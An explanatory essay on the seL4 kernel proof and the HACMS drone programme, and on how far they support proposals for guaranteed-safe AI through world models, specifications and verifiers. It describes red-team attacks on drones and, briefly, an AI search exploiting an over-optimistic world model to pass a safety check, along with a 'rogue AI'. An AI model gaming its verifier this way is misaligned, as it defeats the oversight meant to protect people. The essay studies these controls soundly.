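# Galois, HACMS and seL4 as precedents for guaranteed-safe AI

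## What seL4 and HACMS proved, and what Galois built

Formal verification means giving a machine-checkable mathematical proof that a system meets a written specification under stated assumptions. In 2009 a group of Australian researchers did this for seL4, the small core of an operating system. From 2012 the US defence research agency DARPA funded HACMS (High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems), a programme in which several organisations used seL4 and other tools to rebuild the software of drones. Professional hackers who had easily taken over the original drones could not take over the rebuilt ones. Galois, an American software company, wrote the autopilot for one of the rebuilt drones. This work is now part of a dispute about artificial intelligence. Some AI safety researchers want powerful AI systems to carry mathematical guarantees of safety, an approach they call guaranteed-safe AI, and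 they cite seL4 and HACMS as evidence that it can be done. How strongly the two projects support that claim depends on what the engineers proved, about which software, and what they assumed.

### What a proof adds to a test

*seL4*, the seL4 team's short account of its work, gives a one-line example, a function that divides the smaller of two whole numbers by the larger. It returns x/y if x is less than y, and y/x otherwise. Two tests, one with x = 4, y = 2 and the other with x = 8, y = 16, run every line and take both branches, so they satisfy the usual measures of coverage. The function still crashes on x = 0, y = −1 and on x = −1, y = 0, because in both cases it divides by zero.

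To verify the function, someone writes a specification, a precise mathematical statement of what it must or must not do. It might require the function to return the smaller of x and y divided by the larger, for all x and y, and never to perform an operation that the programming language leaves undefined. The proof must cover all inputs at once. In the first branch, it requires y to be nonzero, but the only available fact is that x < y. That doesn't rule out y = 0, so the proof fails exactly where the bug is. If the programmer adds a check for zero, the proof still fails until they also handle −2,147,483,648 divided by −1, which gives a number one too large to store as a 32-bit integer.

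A finished proof covers all 2⁶⁴ pairs of inputs, which are far too many to test one by one. But somebody still has to decide what the function should return when the divisor is zero, and no theorem shows whether that decision is a good one. The proof also relies on the processor and the proof checker working correctly. Both are part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a proof to hold for the real system, including the specification.

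### The seL4 proof

A kernel is the part of an operating system that runs with full privileges on the hardware, so nothing protects the rest of the machine from a bug in it. A microkernel keeps that part as small as possible. seL4 controls memory, isolates programs from one another and passes messages between them. Nearly everything else, including device drivers, runs as an unprivileged program. The team at NICTA, a research institute that later became Data61, wrote the kernel from scratch with the proof in mind. It had 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly code.

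The team proved functional correctness, which means that the abstract specification allows everything the C code can do. An executable specification, derived from a working prototype, sits between the two. The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does, the executable specification describes how, and the C code does it efficiently. For example, the abstract specification lets the scheduler, which chooses the program to run next, pick any program that is ready. The executable specification narrows this to a fixed rule based on priorities and turns, and the C code implements that rule with pointers and arrays.

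Refinement proofs connect the layers. Write s for a state of the more detailed machine, σ for a state of the more abstract one, and R(s, σ) for the claim that the two correspond. The team had to show that whenever R(s, σ) holds and the detailed machine can step from s to s′, the abstract machine can step from σ to some σ′ for which R(s′, σ′) holds. If this is true of every step, the detailed machine can never do anything the abstract one could not. The executable specification refines the abstract one and the C code refines the executable one, so the C code refines the abstract specification. User programs in this model can change the memory they have access to in any way, so the theorem covers malicious programs as well as buggy ones.

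This rules out several familiar kinds of attack. The verified code has no buffer overflows (writing past the end of a block of memory), it never follows a null pointer, and every call to the kernel returns. The team cautioned that this does not make seL4 "secure for all purposes", because security must be defined separately and depends on the whole system.

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes later proofs that seL4 enforces integrity (no program can change data unless the access policy allows it) and confidentiality (no program can learn another's data without permission). It also describes a proof that the compiled binary matches the C code. An automatic tool translates the binary into logic and checks each function against the meaning of its C source. Before this, anyone relying on the proof about the C code had to trust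 the compiler.

The same paper sets out the effort:

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
| General proof tools, libraries and automation | 9 |
| Functional correctness proof for seL4 itself | 11 |
| Security proofs | 4.1 |
| Verification of the compiled binary | 2 |

The kernel's own correctness proof took about five times as much work as the kernel, and tools that other projects could reuse took almost as much work as the proof. The team estimated that a second kernel built the same way would need about 8 person-years for code and proof together. The original proof ran to 200,000 lines. By 2014 the proofs and specifications, including the later security results, had reached 480,000 lines.

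While proving that the C code matched the executable specification, the team found 160 defects, of which testing, early use and static analysis had caught only 16. Most were typos or misreadings, but many could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. One feature added late changed less than 5% of the verified code but broke assumptions used throughout the proof, and repairing the proof took about a person-year.

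### What the proof assumes

In 2009 the theorem depended on the correctness of the C compiler, the assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware. Verifying the binary replaced the assumption about the compiler with a much smaller one about the verification tool, at least for the processors and settings that the tool supports. The other assumptions remain, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* still lists about 340 lines of assembly on ARM processors, some 1,200 lines of start-up code, and the routines that manage caches and address translation. The team once verified an earlier version of the start-up code down to an executable design, but the current kernel proof begins after the kernel has loaded correctly.

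A device with direct memory access, such as a network card, may write to memory without going through the processor's memory protection, and could overwrite the kernel even if the kernel's code is correct. The proof assumes that such devices are absent or behave correctly. In practice, someone has to verify their drivers or use additional hardware to restrict the devices' memory access. Timing channels are a gap only in the confidentiality proof. One program can sometimes infer another's secrets from how long operations take, and the hardware model does not capture this. According to slides by NICTA (2013), the confidentiality theorem at that time also required direct memory access to be off and the communication channels between partitions to stay fixed.

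The later record fits this division well. The seL4 project reports that no functional correctness defect has appeared in the verified code since 2009, in more than fifteen years of testing and use. Developers did find defects in configurations without a proof, such as the multicore version, and small ones in the start-up code and in the assumptions about hardware and compilers. This is good evidence for the method, even though it comes from the inventors, but attackers can also use it to decide which parts of the system to target.

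### HACMS and the red team

The seL4 proof and CompCert, a C compiler with a proof of correctness, persuaded DARPA to fund HACMS. In its *HACMS* announcement, DARPA set the goal of building tools that would generate control software from a specification, along with a machine-checkable proof that the software was functionally correct and met its safety and security policies.

One group of researchers worked on ground vehicles, and another, the Air Team, worked on aircraft under the leadership of Rockwell Collins. The Air Team's project cost US$18 million and ran for four and a half years, according to *SMACCM*, a page by the seL4 research group, Trustworthy Systems. The team experimented on an open-source quadcopter, then applied its methods to Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter large enough for two optional pilots. A "red team" of professional attackers worked against the Air Team.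 Pike (2013) identifies them as Draper, AIS and the University of Oxford.

*The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) gives the managers' account of the tests. The red team had six weeks with each version of the vehicles and received all documentation and source code. It could attack only remotely, without physical access or hardware attacks. The team connected to the original quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator's commands, crashed the operator's computer and took control. The team also compromised the original helicopter and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

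Sixteen months into the programme, the Air Team delivered a rebuilt quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code. The researchers had proved that the software was memory-safe (it never reads or writes memory it should not), that it dropped every malformed or unauthenticated message, and that any valid message reaching the aircraft would eventually take effect. Six weeks of attacks failed. This version had nearly all the functions of the original but only about 80% of its GPS waypoint navigation. It did not yet use seL4, so this first success came from the other tools.

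seL4 came in during the second phase, on a separate mission computer, which ran security-critical code in one partition and an ordinary Linux system with camera software in another. The red team again failed to break in from outside. The researchers then gave it administrator rights inside the Linux partition, and it still could not get out or disturb the flight. In one test it attacked from on board while the quadcopter was flying, and destroyed the camera application while the aircraft flew on. In February 2017 the helicopter went through a similar test with a safety pilot aboard, attacked by rogue camera software and by a virus from a USB stick. The pilot never touched the controls.

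By then the helicopter also had a geofence, a monitor that overrides other software to keep the aircraft inside a set area. The team proved the monitor functionally correct and relied on seL4 to protect it from tampering.

These terms were generous to the attacker, but six weeks of failed attacks are only evidence that the system was secure, not proof. The red team was also not entirely an outsider. Fisher notes in *Formal Methods at Scale* that it sat in on design meetings, which gave it more knowledge to attack with and gave the designers early warning of what it might try.

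### How seL4 confines an attacker

The test with administrator rights is the one that depends most directly on the seL4 proof. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, an article by the seL4 team, explains the design. Linux runs inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer, on top of seL4. A separate component holds the cryptographic keys and checks commands from the ground before passing them to the flight computer. Access to anything requires a capability, a token in the kernel's keeping that names an object, such as a region of memory or a message channel, and the rights its holder has over it. Suppose an attacker already controls Linux:

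1. The attacker can run any code inside the virtual machine and wreck the camera software. Nothing in the design prevents that.
2. The attacker tries to overwrite the component that checks commands. The virtual machine has no capability for that memory, and by the integrity theorem no sequence of calls to the kernel can change it.
3. The attacker tries to obtain the missing capability. A further theorem, authority confinement, rules this out: no component ever gains more authority than the access policy gives it.
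4. The attacker breaks the program that simulates the hardware for Linux. This gains little, because seL4 holds that program to the same compartment.
5. The attacker tries to command the flight computer. The only route runs through the checking component, which discards anything without valid authentication, and the attacker cannot read the keys.
6. The attacker sends false camera data over the one channel available. The software that receives it validates it first, and this is the worst the attacker can do.

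The seL4 theorems establish what the attacker can do to memory and access rights. They do not show that the checking component checks commands properly. The seL4 team assumed that it does and that the cryptography is sound, and did not account for radio jamming.

The argument also holds only if the access rights match the design. A system of this size contains tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, and one wrong entry could create a vulnerability. The team therefore used a tool, CAmkES, to generate the configuration from a description of the components, along with a proof that the configuration matches the description.

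### Galois's share

seL4 is not a Galois product. NICTA built it, with CAmkES and a smaller operating system called eChronos. Rockwell Collins and the University of Minnesota built the tools for analysing a vehicle's overall architecture. Boeing's engineers, who were not verification specialists, did most of the work of rebuilding the helicopter's software. Galois, which Pike (2014), in *Programming Languages for High-Assurance Autonomous Vehicles*, describes as a company specialising in software-intensive critical systems, contributed two programming languages and the quadcopter's autopilot.

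The first language, Ivory, generates C code for small embedded computers and leaves out the features of C that cause most memory errors. Arrays have a fixed length, pointers are never null, and a program that returns a pointer to memory about to be freed does not compile. Ivory also inserts automatic checks for arithmetic overflow and division by zero, the two faults in the one-line function above. The second language, Tower, describes the tasks in a system and the channels between them, then generates the code that connects them. It also produces a model of the architecture for the Rockwell Collins and Minnesota tools to analyse.

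*Building Embedded Systems with Embedded DSLs*, by Hickey, Pike and colleagues, reports that the languages took about 14 engineer-months to develop and the autopilot, SMACCMPilot, another 22. Roughly 10,000 lines of hand-written Ivory, plus drivers and machine-generated message code, produced 48,000 lines of C. Boeing also used Ivory on the helicopter, according to Aviation Today's *DARPA Program Makes Progress with Aircraft Cyber Security Research* (2016).

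This work was quick and took far less effort per line than the seL4 proof because the guarantee is much weaker. Ivory rules out whole classes of error by construction, including memory-safety errors, but it does not show that the autopilot flies correctly. SMACCMPilot was also not written entirely in Ivory. In 2014 it still contained a 10,000-line C++ library for combining sensor readings, taken from an older open-source autopilot. Galois' *HACMS* page called the result "hack-proof", in quotation marks, and further down described it as "alpha-quality software".

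### What remained unproved

In 2017, Darren Cofer of Rockwell Collins went much further than the project's technical papers do. He said the team had proofs that its systems "do not have vulnerabilities that can be exploited by an attacker", as quoted in Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017).

Most of the software on the vehicles was never verified. The seL4 team says so in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, and presents verifying only the most critical parts as the point of the method. The method works when isolating components is enough to secure a property. When a property depends on the behaviour of many trusted components, or of very large ones, the team expects that "returns will diminish".

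Fisher and colleagues warn that even a sound proof's results hold only if its assumptions do, and that the guarantee may be weaker than its users need. They cite CompCert, a verified compiler in which a tool that tests compilers with random programs found bugs. The bugs were in a part the proof did not cover and in the model of the hardware. *UAV Resilience Against Stealthy Attacks* (2025) describes an attack model that threatens the HACMS approach to securing drones when nothing else supplements it.

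No one combined the separate theorems into one about a whole aircraft. The seL4 team wrote that "the tools do not yet provide an overall proof of system security". The step from the kernel's theorems to the security analysis of the vehicle remained informal. The automatic proofs for communication code covered only one of several kinds of connection. The proof that the system starts with the correct access rights was about a precise model of the start-up program, not its code. The team thought an end-to-end theorem was feasible with more work, but did not have one when the helicopter flew.

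## How proponents of guaranteed-safe AI argue from these cases

The HACMS theorems are about how software behaves, such as what a kernel lets a program do to memory or which messages an autopilot accepts. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI want proofs about what happens in the world when an AI system acts. Some cite seL4 and HACMS in support, but others mention neither, and those who do cite them don't all draw the same conclusion.

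### What guaranteed-safe AI means

The standard definition comes from a position paper by seventeen researchers, including the AI scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, define a guaranteed-safe system as one that carries a quantitative safety guarantee. Three components produce the guarantee:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
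- The safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier checks whether the AI meets the specification, relative to the world model, and issues a certificate that outsiders can audit.

In one of the paper's examples, an AI system designs DNA sequences. The world model relates molecular structure to disease, and the specification rules out sequences that someone could use to make a pathogen. Each sequence goes to the synthesiser only if the verifier finds that the risk stays below a cautious limit. The AI can be a complete black box, because the guarantee comes from checking its output. A verifier can also check a whole controller before anyone switches it on. The paper also recommends monitoring the system afterwards, with a simpler backup controller that takes over if events stop matching the world model.

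An appendix gives the definition in symbols. A policy π chooses the AI's next action from everything it has observed and done so far. A world model m takes the current state of the world and an action, and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next. The set can contain several distributions because some uncertainties, such as how a person will react, have no known probabilities. A specification ψ assigns a value ψ(π, m) between 0 and 1 to each pair of policy and world model, and the verifier computes or estimates that value. The system meets the definition if the value falls within a permitted range. If ψ(π, m) is the highest probability of a fatal accident under the model, for example, the permitted range might be anything below one in a million.

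The definition also requires the world model to cover every future effect that matters to the specification. Where feasible, the model should be a sound over-approximation, meaning that it includes everything the real system can do and possibly more, so anything safe in the model is also safe in reality.

"Guaranteed" covers more in guaranteed-safe AI than it did for seL4. The guarantee may be a proof that the system always meets the specification, an upper limit on the probability that it fails, or an estimate that approaches such a limit as the verifier gets more computing time. "Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" grades verifiers from level 0, with no quantitative guarantee, to level 10, with a proof short enough for people to read and check, and regards only levels 8 to 10 as strong. It grades world models on a separate scale, with a trained black-box simulator at level 1 and a model verified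 against the laws of physics at level 4.

### Proof-carrying code

Two of the seventeen had made a more radical proposal a year earlier. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes attaching the proof to the program itself. It builds on proof-carrying code, which the computer scientist George Necula developed in the 1990s. A program arrives with a formal proof that running it will satisfy a given specification, and the computer can check the proof before running the program.

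Tegmark and Omohundro propose that AI first discover useful algorithms and knowledge, then rewrite them as proof-carrying code. A global standard would then require powerful hardware and operating systems to refuse any program without a proof suited to the risk. The same kind of check would control physical equipment, so a drone would not fly and a DNA synthesiser would not run without a proof of safety. Tegmark and Omohundro expect that the programs people deploy will generally not be neural networks, which they consider too messy to verify. Other AI tools would extract what a network has learned and turn it into ordinary code. Dalrymple and colleagues, by contrast, are willing to leave the network as it is and check its output.

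The essay's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Part of the argument rests on Gödel's completeness theorem, under which any statement true in all models has a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro infer that if a safety property has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, which a sufficiently powerful AI may find. At most, this shows that people need proofs. seL4 is relevant to the separate question of whether they can get them.

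### Who cites seL4 and HACMS

Tegmark and Omohundro mention seL4 once in their essay and do not mention HACMS or Galois. They divide producing proof-carrying code into four tasks: discovering the algorithm, writing the specification, writing the code and proving that the code meets the specification. They say the last two are the hard ones, and cite seL4 to show that humans can do them "with gargantuan effort". They then say that if provably safe infrastructure is to solve the AGI safety problem, AI must build such systems "rapidly and at scale". They use seL4 as evidence both that the work is possible and that people cannot do enough of it by hand.

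Dalrymple and colleagues cite neither seL4 nor HACMS. They point to aircraft, nuclear power plants and medical devices, which must pass exceptionally strict safety certification, and to bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade. These examples show that engineers can reach high, measurable standards of safety, but they provide little evidence about whether anyone can prove a complicated program correct. Dalrymple and colleagues comment only once on how verified systems have fared in practice, when they warn that attackers have broken into some of them through physical weaknesses in the hardware.

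Even so, one of their proposals closely resembles HACMS. An AI "software engineer" would infer what an old program is supposed to do, write a replacement and prove that the replacement has no bugs. The HACMS researchers had already rebuilt much of an existing drone's software by hand with high-assurance tools, though with weaker guarantees than the proposal calls for.

ARIA, a British government research funding agency, runs a programme on guaranteed-safe AI. The programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposes a "gatekeeper" that checks an AI agent against a world model and a specification. The thesis is mainly about AI that would run or advise on things like electricity grids, supply chains and clinical trials. It cites neither seL4 nor HACMS.

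Nora Ammann, another of the seventeen authors, names both in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*. She writes that HACMS "established the feasibility of using formal methods to eliminate all exploitable bugs". She is responding to critics who had objected that success with software is weak evidence about physical systems. Elsewhere in the reply she argues that the method can extend to them, but in this passage she sets that question aside and argues that securing software would be valuable by itself.

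In May 2026 ARIA published version 2.0 of its thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI*, which makes cybersecurity the programme's first application. HACMS, she writes, "showed this was possible in principle", because verified components such as seL4 withstood professional attackers on real vehicles. She adds that proof effort "has historically scaled poorly with system size" and that AI tools could change this. Applications in energy, transport and medical devices are to follow as the tools mature. Her reading list adds the original seL4 paper and the HACMS managers' account to the 2024 version's.

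Ammann wrote both texts that cite HACMS, and both cite it as evidence about securing software. Tegmark and Omohundro make a larger inference in their essay, arguing in two sentences from a verified kernel to the control of AGI.

### Three premises and two conclusions

None of these texts sets out the whole argument from precedent step by step. Put together, it has three premises:

1. seL4 and HACMS show that engineers can prove real systems free of whole classes of flaws, and that such systems withstand expert attackers.
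2. The method extends from software to AI systems that act in the world.
3. The main obstacle has been human labour, which AI can now supply.

Premises 1 and 3 are enough to support the conclusion that people can secure critical software by proof. The conclusion that people can guarantee how an AI behaves in the world requires premise 2 as well.

Even the conclusion about software depends heavily on the labour premise. At the pace of the seL4 correctness proof, about 800 lines of C per person-year, a million lines would take more than 1,200 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code. Proponents think AI can do this work without anyone having to trust the AI, because a proof is hard to find but easy to check. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker of only 300 lines of Python that can verify arbitrary proofs in standard mathematics. If an AI submits a faulty proof, a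 correct checker rejects it. The checker can't establish whether the specification describes the right behaviour, so Tegmark and Omohundro leave the specification to humans, with AI assistance.

Premise 2 is a different sort of claim. The examples in Dalrymple and colleagues show how much more it asks of the world model:

| Task for the AI | What the specification requires | What the world model describes |
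|---|---|---|
| Translate a program from C to Rust | The same behaviour, without certain classes of vulnerability | Permitted inputs and what an attacker can do |
| Drive a car | Rules of safe and lawful driving, in order of priority | The rest of the car, other road users, the road and the weather |
| Diagnose and treat disease | A precise diagnosis and effective treatment | The human body and environmental causes of disease |
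| Stabilise the climate | A stable climate and healthy ecosystems | How the climate responds to each intervention |

In the first row, the world model is a short list of assumptions, much like the one behind seL4. The seL4 proof includes a simple over-approximation of the kernel's surroundings: user programs may do anything to the memory they can reach. The proof can allow this because the processor's memory protection keeps those programs away from everything else. A traffic model can't make such a broad assumption, because if other drivers might do anything at any moment, no way of driving is provably safe. The modeller has to rule out some behaviour and be correct that drivers won't do it.

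HACMS offers little help with this step. The theorem that valid messages to the quadcopter eventually take effect covers the system only as far as the motor controller, not where the aircraft then goes. The precedent therefore bears directly on premise 1, but premise 2 needs other evidence. Ammann doesn't claim that premise 2 holds everywhere. In her reply to critics, she calls electricity grids and supply chains a good fit for the approach but says it is not a promising way to build safe chatbots, because natural language is too open a domain for anyone to specify safety formally.

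### Did HACMS eliminate all exploitable bugs?

Ammann's description of HACMS is close to the title of its managers' article, which ends "using formal methods to eliminate exploitable bugs", but she adds the word "all". In the article, Fisher and colleagues claim much less. The programme's premise, they write, was that formal methods could make systems "significantly more secure than current norms", without "many of the kinds of bugs that hackers currently exploit", such as buffer and integer overflows.

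They also restrict the article to implementation mistakes, which they call "only one aspect of security". Other aspects include the system's architecture and configuration, the strength of its passwords, software from other suppliers and the hardware. HACMS assumed the hardware was correct, and its managers limited the tests to remote attacks because those can hit many vehicles at once.

An example from the same article shows how much this leaves out. In 2011 the security researchers Tadayoshi Kohno and Stefan Savage demonstrated four ways to take over a car's software without touching the car:

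- They could infect a repair shop's diagnostic computer, which passed the virus on when a mechanic plugged it in.
- They could exploit a programming error in the Bluetooth system for hands-free calls.
- They could break the authentication of the car's built-in phone connection, which took 128 calls on average.
- They could hide extra data in a song, which caused a buffer overflow in the CD player.

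Memory-safe code of the kind HACMS produced would stop the attack through the CD player and probably the one through Bluetooth. It would not by itself stop the other two, because a car can run flawless code and still trust an infected computer or use a weak authentication protocol. Formal methods can deal with such design flaws too, but only if someone thinks to specify the property the attacker would violate.

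On the vehicles, the researchers often limited the damage bugs could do instead of eliminating them. Any exploitable bugs in the drone's Linux system were still there when the red team attacked from inside it, but because of seL4 they no longer gave an attacker control of the aircraft. This is a real achievement, though not the one Ammann's sentence describes, and it is probably more useful than eliminating bugs for large systems that nobody will ever verify completely.

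A narrower version of her claim is defensible. Engineers can remove every bug of the kinds a theorem covers from the code it covers, as long as the theorem's assumptions hold. seL4's record since 2009 supports this for one small program. Ammann's 2026 wording is much closer to the evidence, because she credits verified components with holding up under attack and adds "in principle". Premise 1 is defensible if limited to the claim that proof can remove whole classes of flaws from the most critical parts of a real system, and that vehicles built this way resisted weeks of remote attack by professionals.

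### What secure software would be worth

The case for securing software doesn't depend, at least at first, on securing all of it. Ammann argues that AI bug-finding tools help attackers as much as defenders, since either side can run them on the same code. A proof favours the defender because it rules out every flaw of the kind it covers. She adds that secure power grids, water supplies and transport systems would limit the damage that a malicious person or a rogue AI could do, and make it easier for society to manage the arrival of more powerful AI.

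Other proponents also treat security as an early benefit that doesn't depend on the rest of the plan. Tegmark and Omohundro want to keep outsiders from stealing or exploiting powerful AI systems. Dalrymple and colleagues think that provable cybersecurity, remote kill switches and verified sensors may be feasible even if their most ambitious proposals are not.

This is the strongest use anyone makes of the precedent, since it asks for more of what seL4 and HACMS already delivered. But Ammann goes too far when she says verified software could plausibly let defenders "exit the cyber cat-and-mouse game entirely". Attackers could still exploit the hardware, unverified code, the system's users and any gaps in the specification. Tegmark and Omohundro unintentionally supply an example. They call it "quite easy" to specify that nobody can get into a computer without valid credentials, then recall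 that for 15 years the code guarding US nuclear missiles against unauthorised launch was 00000000. A lock proven to meet their specification would still have opened for anyone who entered eight zeros.

Secure software also limits only what an AI can break into. An AI system that runs a power grid already has valid credentials, so a proof that the grid's computers reject intruders doesn't restrict the commands the AI can send. Guaranteeing that those commands are safe requires a sound model of the grid.

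## Whether proofs about software carry over to AI in the world

A C program has a fixed meaning. Once the seL4 team had written down what each C operation does, they could determine by logic alone whether the kernel met its specification, provided the hardware behaved as assumed. An AI system that treats patients or trades shares affects people, cells and markets, and nobody can write down exactly how those behave. Critics use this difference to argue against premise 2, the claim that the method extends from software to AI systems that act in the world.

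Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* names the two most substantive critiques she knows: Andrew Dickson's essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* and a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds. Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a software-testing library with about a million users, says he likes formal verification but thinks its advocates claim too much.

### Proving things about a neural network

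*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) first argues that even a small language model has a few billion parameters, far more than verification tools can usefully handle. Treating those parameters as exact real numbers would simplify the mathematics, but computers round them, so the conclusions would not apply to the model that runs.

Galois took a similar view in *Formal methods + AI*, a blog article from 2023 or early 2024, writing that the vast majority of machine-learning models "simply do not lend themselves to formal verification". Most of the new verification techniques worked only on fairly small networks. Specifications were perhaps a harder problem. To prove that a network recognises stop signs, someone must first define which arrangements of pixels are a stop sign, and engineers use machine learning precisely where nobody has such a definition.

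The company's 2026 web pages are more optimistic, but mostly about a different task. Galois' *AI + formal methods* still describes AI models' reasoning as opaque, and offers proofs that "critical outputs and properties" of AI systems meet specifications. Galois' *formal methods* lists a neural network for avoiding aircraft collisions among the things formal methods can verify, but that is a far narrower system than a language model. Galois' *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning (AI/ML)* makes the strongest promise, to "eliminate broad classes of errors" in critical AI systems, but gives no method or result to support it.

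Ammann largely agrees that verifying large networks is intractable, but replies that guaranteed-safe AI only tries to verify the actions they propose. Steve Omohundro, Tegmark's co-author, makes the same point in a comment below her post. This answers the objection, and seL4 likewise needs no proof about the programs that run on it. But the verifier now needs a trustworthy model of what each action will do, and Hatfield-Dodds objects that this hasn't solved the problem: "you've just moved it around a bit".

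He also doubts that people could rely on verified tools in place of general AI agents, because ordinary code won't match machine learning at what machine learning does best, and because anyone can turn a tool into an agent by repeatedly asking it for the best next action and sending the answers to a robot. Omohundro agrees that the conversion is easy and concludes that society needs infrastructure AI cannot subvert. This is an argument for securing software, and it needs only premises 1 and 3.

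### A model that is rough but sound

Dickson's main example is the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had verified that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the physical landing would succeed, or that a short circuit or faulty transistor wouldn't stop the software. Dickson adds that about half of all Mars missions have failed, and that software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so even perfect software would leave about four-fifths of it.

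He also argues that a model of the world is useless without detailed data about its starting state. Predicting what a virus does to a patient, for instance, would require knowing a great deal about that patient's body.

Ammann answers both points with sound over-approximation. A model that bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be true and useful without predicting the exact temperature. Such a bound often doesn't need the complete starting data that an exact prediction requires. For example, engineers can show that the pressure in a boiler stays under a limit without knowing where each molecule is, as long as they know the most heat the burner can supply.

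This answers the demand for exactness, but it doesn't show that anyone can find bounds that are both true and tight enough to be useful in a particular domain. Hatfield-Dodds, in a comment below Ammann's post, calls the claim that this is feasible "risible". Her example of a good abstraction is the simulator for a Google DeepMind table-tennis robot, which represents the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs. The simulator was good enough for the robot to beat most human players, but it has no certified limit on its error.

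DNA synthesis is the example both sides have worked out in the most detail. Hatfield-Dodds says that proving a sequence safe for humans would take "a thousand years of progress in microbiology", because biologists don't know what much of our RNA does. Dickson points out that a leading simulation in 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, while a human body has about 36 trillion cells.

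Ammann replies that a test could model each protein a virus codes for with each protein on the surface of human cells, within a patch of membrane 100 nanometres in radius, instead of simulating a whole body. If no pair could let the virus in, it cannot infect a human. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies, and Ammann says it is too hard for current capabilities. Still, it shows how a cautious model can make a problem much smaller. But the proof would cover only human infection, so a sequence could pass the test and still code for a toxin or a virus that destroys crops.

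Omohundro narrows the claim much further. In his account, a biosafety board would list the permitted sequences, and the proof would show that the synthesiser makes nothing else. He says that he and Tegmark never proposed a system that would work out which sequences are safe. Engineers who can verify a kernel have a fair chance of proving that a synthesiser keeps to a list, but public safety would then depend on the board's judgement. The 2024 position paper, which Omohundro co-wrote, goes further, proposing a world model that relates molecular structure to disease.

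Dalrymple and colleagues offer two more general replies to the charge that the world is too complex to model. The first is that if an AI can plan well enough to endanger humanity, then sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. This doesn't quite follow, because a planner only has to predict what happens along the course it picks, and can correct itself on the way, whereas a safety proof must cover everything that might happen. The second is that every approach to AI safety depends on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit. That is true, and a real advantage over testing, but making assumptions explicit doesn't show that they are correct.

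### How often the model can be wrong

A guarantee can also allow for errors in the model, and Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple formula for this. Suppose someone has proved that a policy is safe for n steps according to the world model, and that at each step the model is wrong with probability at most e, given that it was right at every earlier step. The policy then stays safe through the first step with probability at least 1 − e, through the first two with probability at least (1 − e)², and through all n with probability at least (1 − e)ⁿ.

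If the AI takes one step per second, the formula gives these minimum probabilities of staying safe:

| Running time | e = 0.001 | e = 0.000001 | e = 0.000000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 steps (17 minutes) | 0.37 | 0.999 | 0.999999 |
| 86,400 steps (a day) | about 0 | 0.92 | 0.9999 |
| 31.5 million steps (a year) | about 0 | about 0 | 0.97 |

Even if the proof is flawless, a model with a 99.9% chance of being right at each step guarantees only a 37% chance that the system lasts 17 minutes. The real chance may be much better, because many errors in a model do no harm, but we can't assume that when we state the guarantee.

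The formula is only as accurate as the estimate of e. One way to estimate e is to count the mistakes the model makes in its predictions. After N independent steps without a mistake, a statistician can be 95% confident that e is below about 3/N. To guarantee 99.9% safety for a year at one step per second, e must be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹, and confirming that would take about 3,000 years of observation without a mistake. Engineers could instead watch 3,000 copies of the system for one year, but only if the copies don't all fail for the same reason and later years resemble the first.

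The second condition brings back the weakness of testing that the proof was supposed to avoid. Dalrymple and colleagues themselves warn that a self-driving car's safety record may stop being a guide once human drivers get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. A powerful AI makes this problem worse because it searches for plans that pass the check. If the model is too optimistic about some plans, the search may well find them, so an error rate measured in ordinary operation could be far too low.

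For some kinds of uncertainty, e may have no knowable value. In *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning*, Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) argue that machine learning's main formalisms leave out Knightian uncertainty, the economists' term for uncertainty that can't be quantified. Dalrymple and colleagues' world models are meant to handle it by using sets of distributions, with the verifier required to show that the policy is safe under every one. This covers possibilities whose probability is unknown, but not those that nobody thought to list.

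### Rowhammer and the machine in front of us

Rowhammer, an effect in computer memory, is an example of an unlisted possibility. Memory chips store each bit as a small electric charge. A program that rapidly and repeatedly reads the same rows of memory can disturb the charge in neighbouring rows and flip bits there. Researchers described the effect in 2014, five years after the seL4 proof. Dalrymple and colleagues cite a survey of Rowhammer when they warn about hardware attacks on verified systems.

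An attacker who uses Rowhammer can change memory without holding a capability for it or making a forbidden call to the kernel. The seL4 theorems stay true, but they assume that memory keeps what software last wrote to it, which is false on a vulnerable chip. If a sound over-approximation of memory allowed any bit to flip at any time, no program would be provably safe, so someone has to find a limit on when bits flip that holds for every chip in use. If even the simple model of a memory chip has this gap, models of traffic or disease probably have many more.

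Proponents want to extend the proofs from software to hardware. Tegmark and Omohundro propose building larger systems from simple sensors, memory devices and processors, each with a proof based on physics and a way of revealing tampering. Such a system would answer the objection if someone built it. Omohundro acknowledges that proofs against physical attack go beyond today's common practice.

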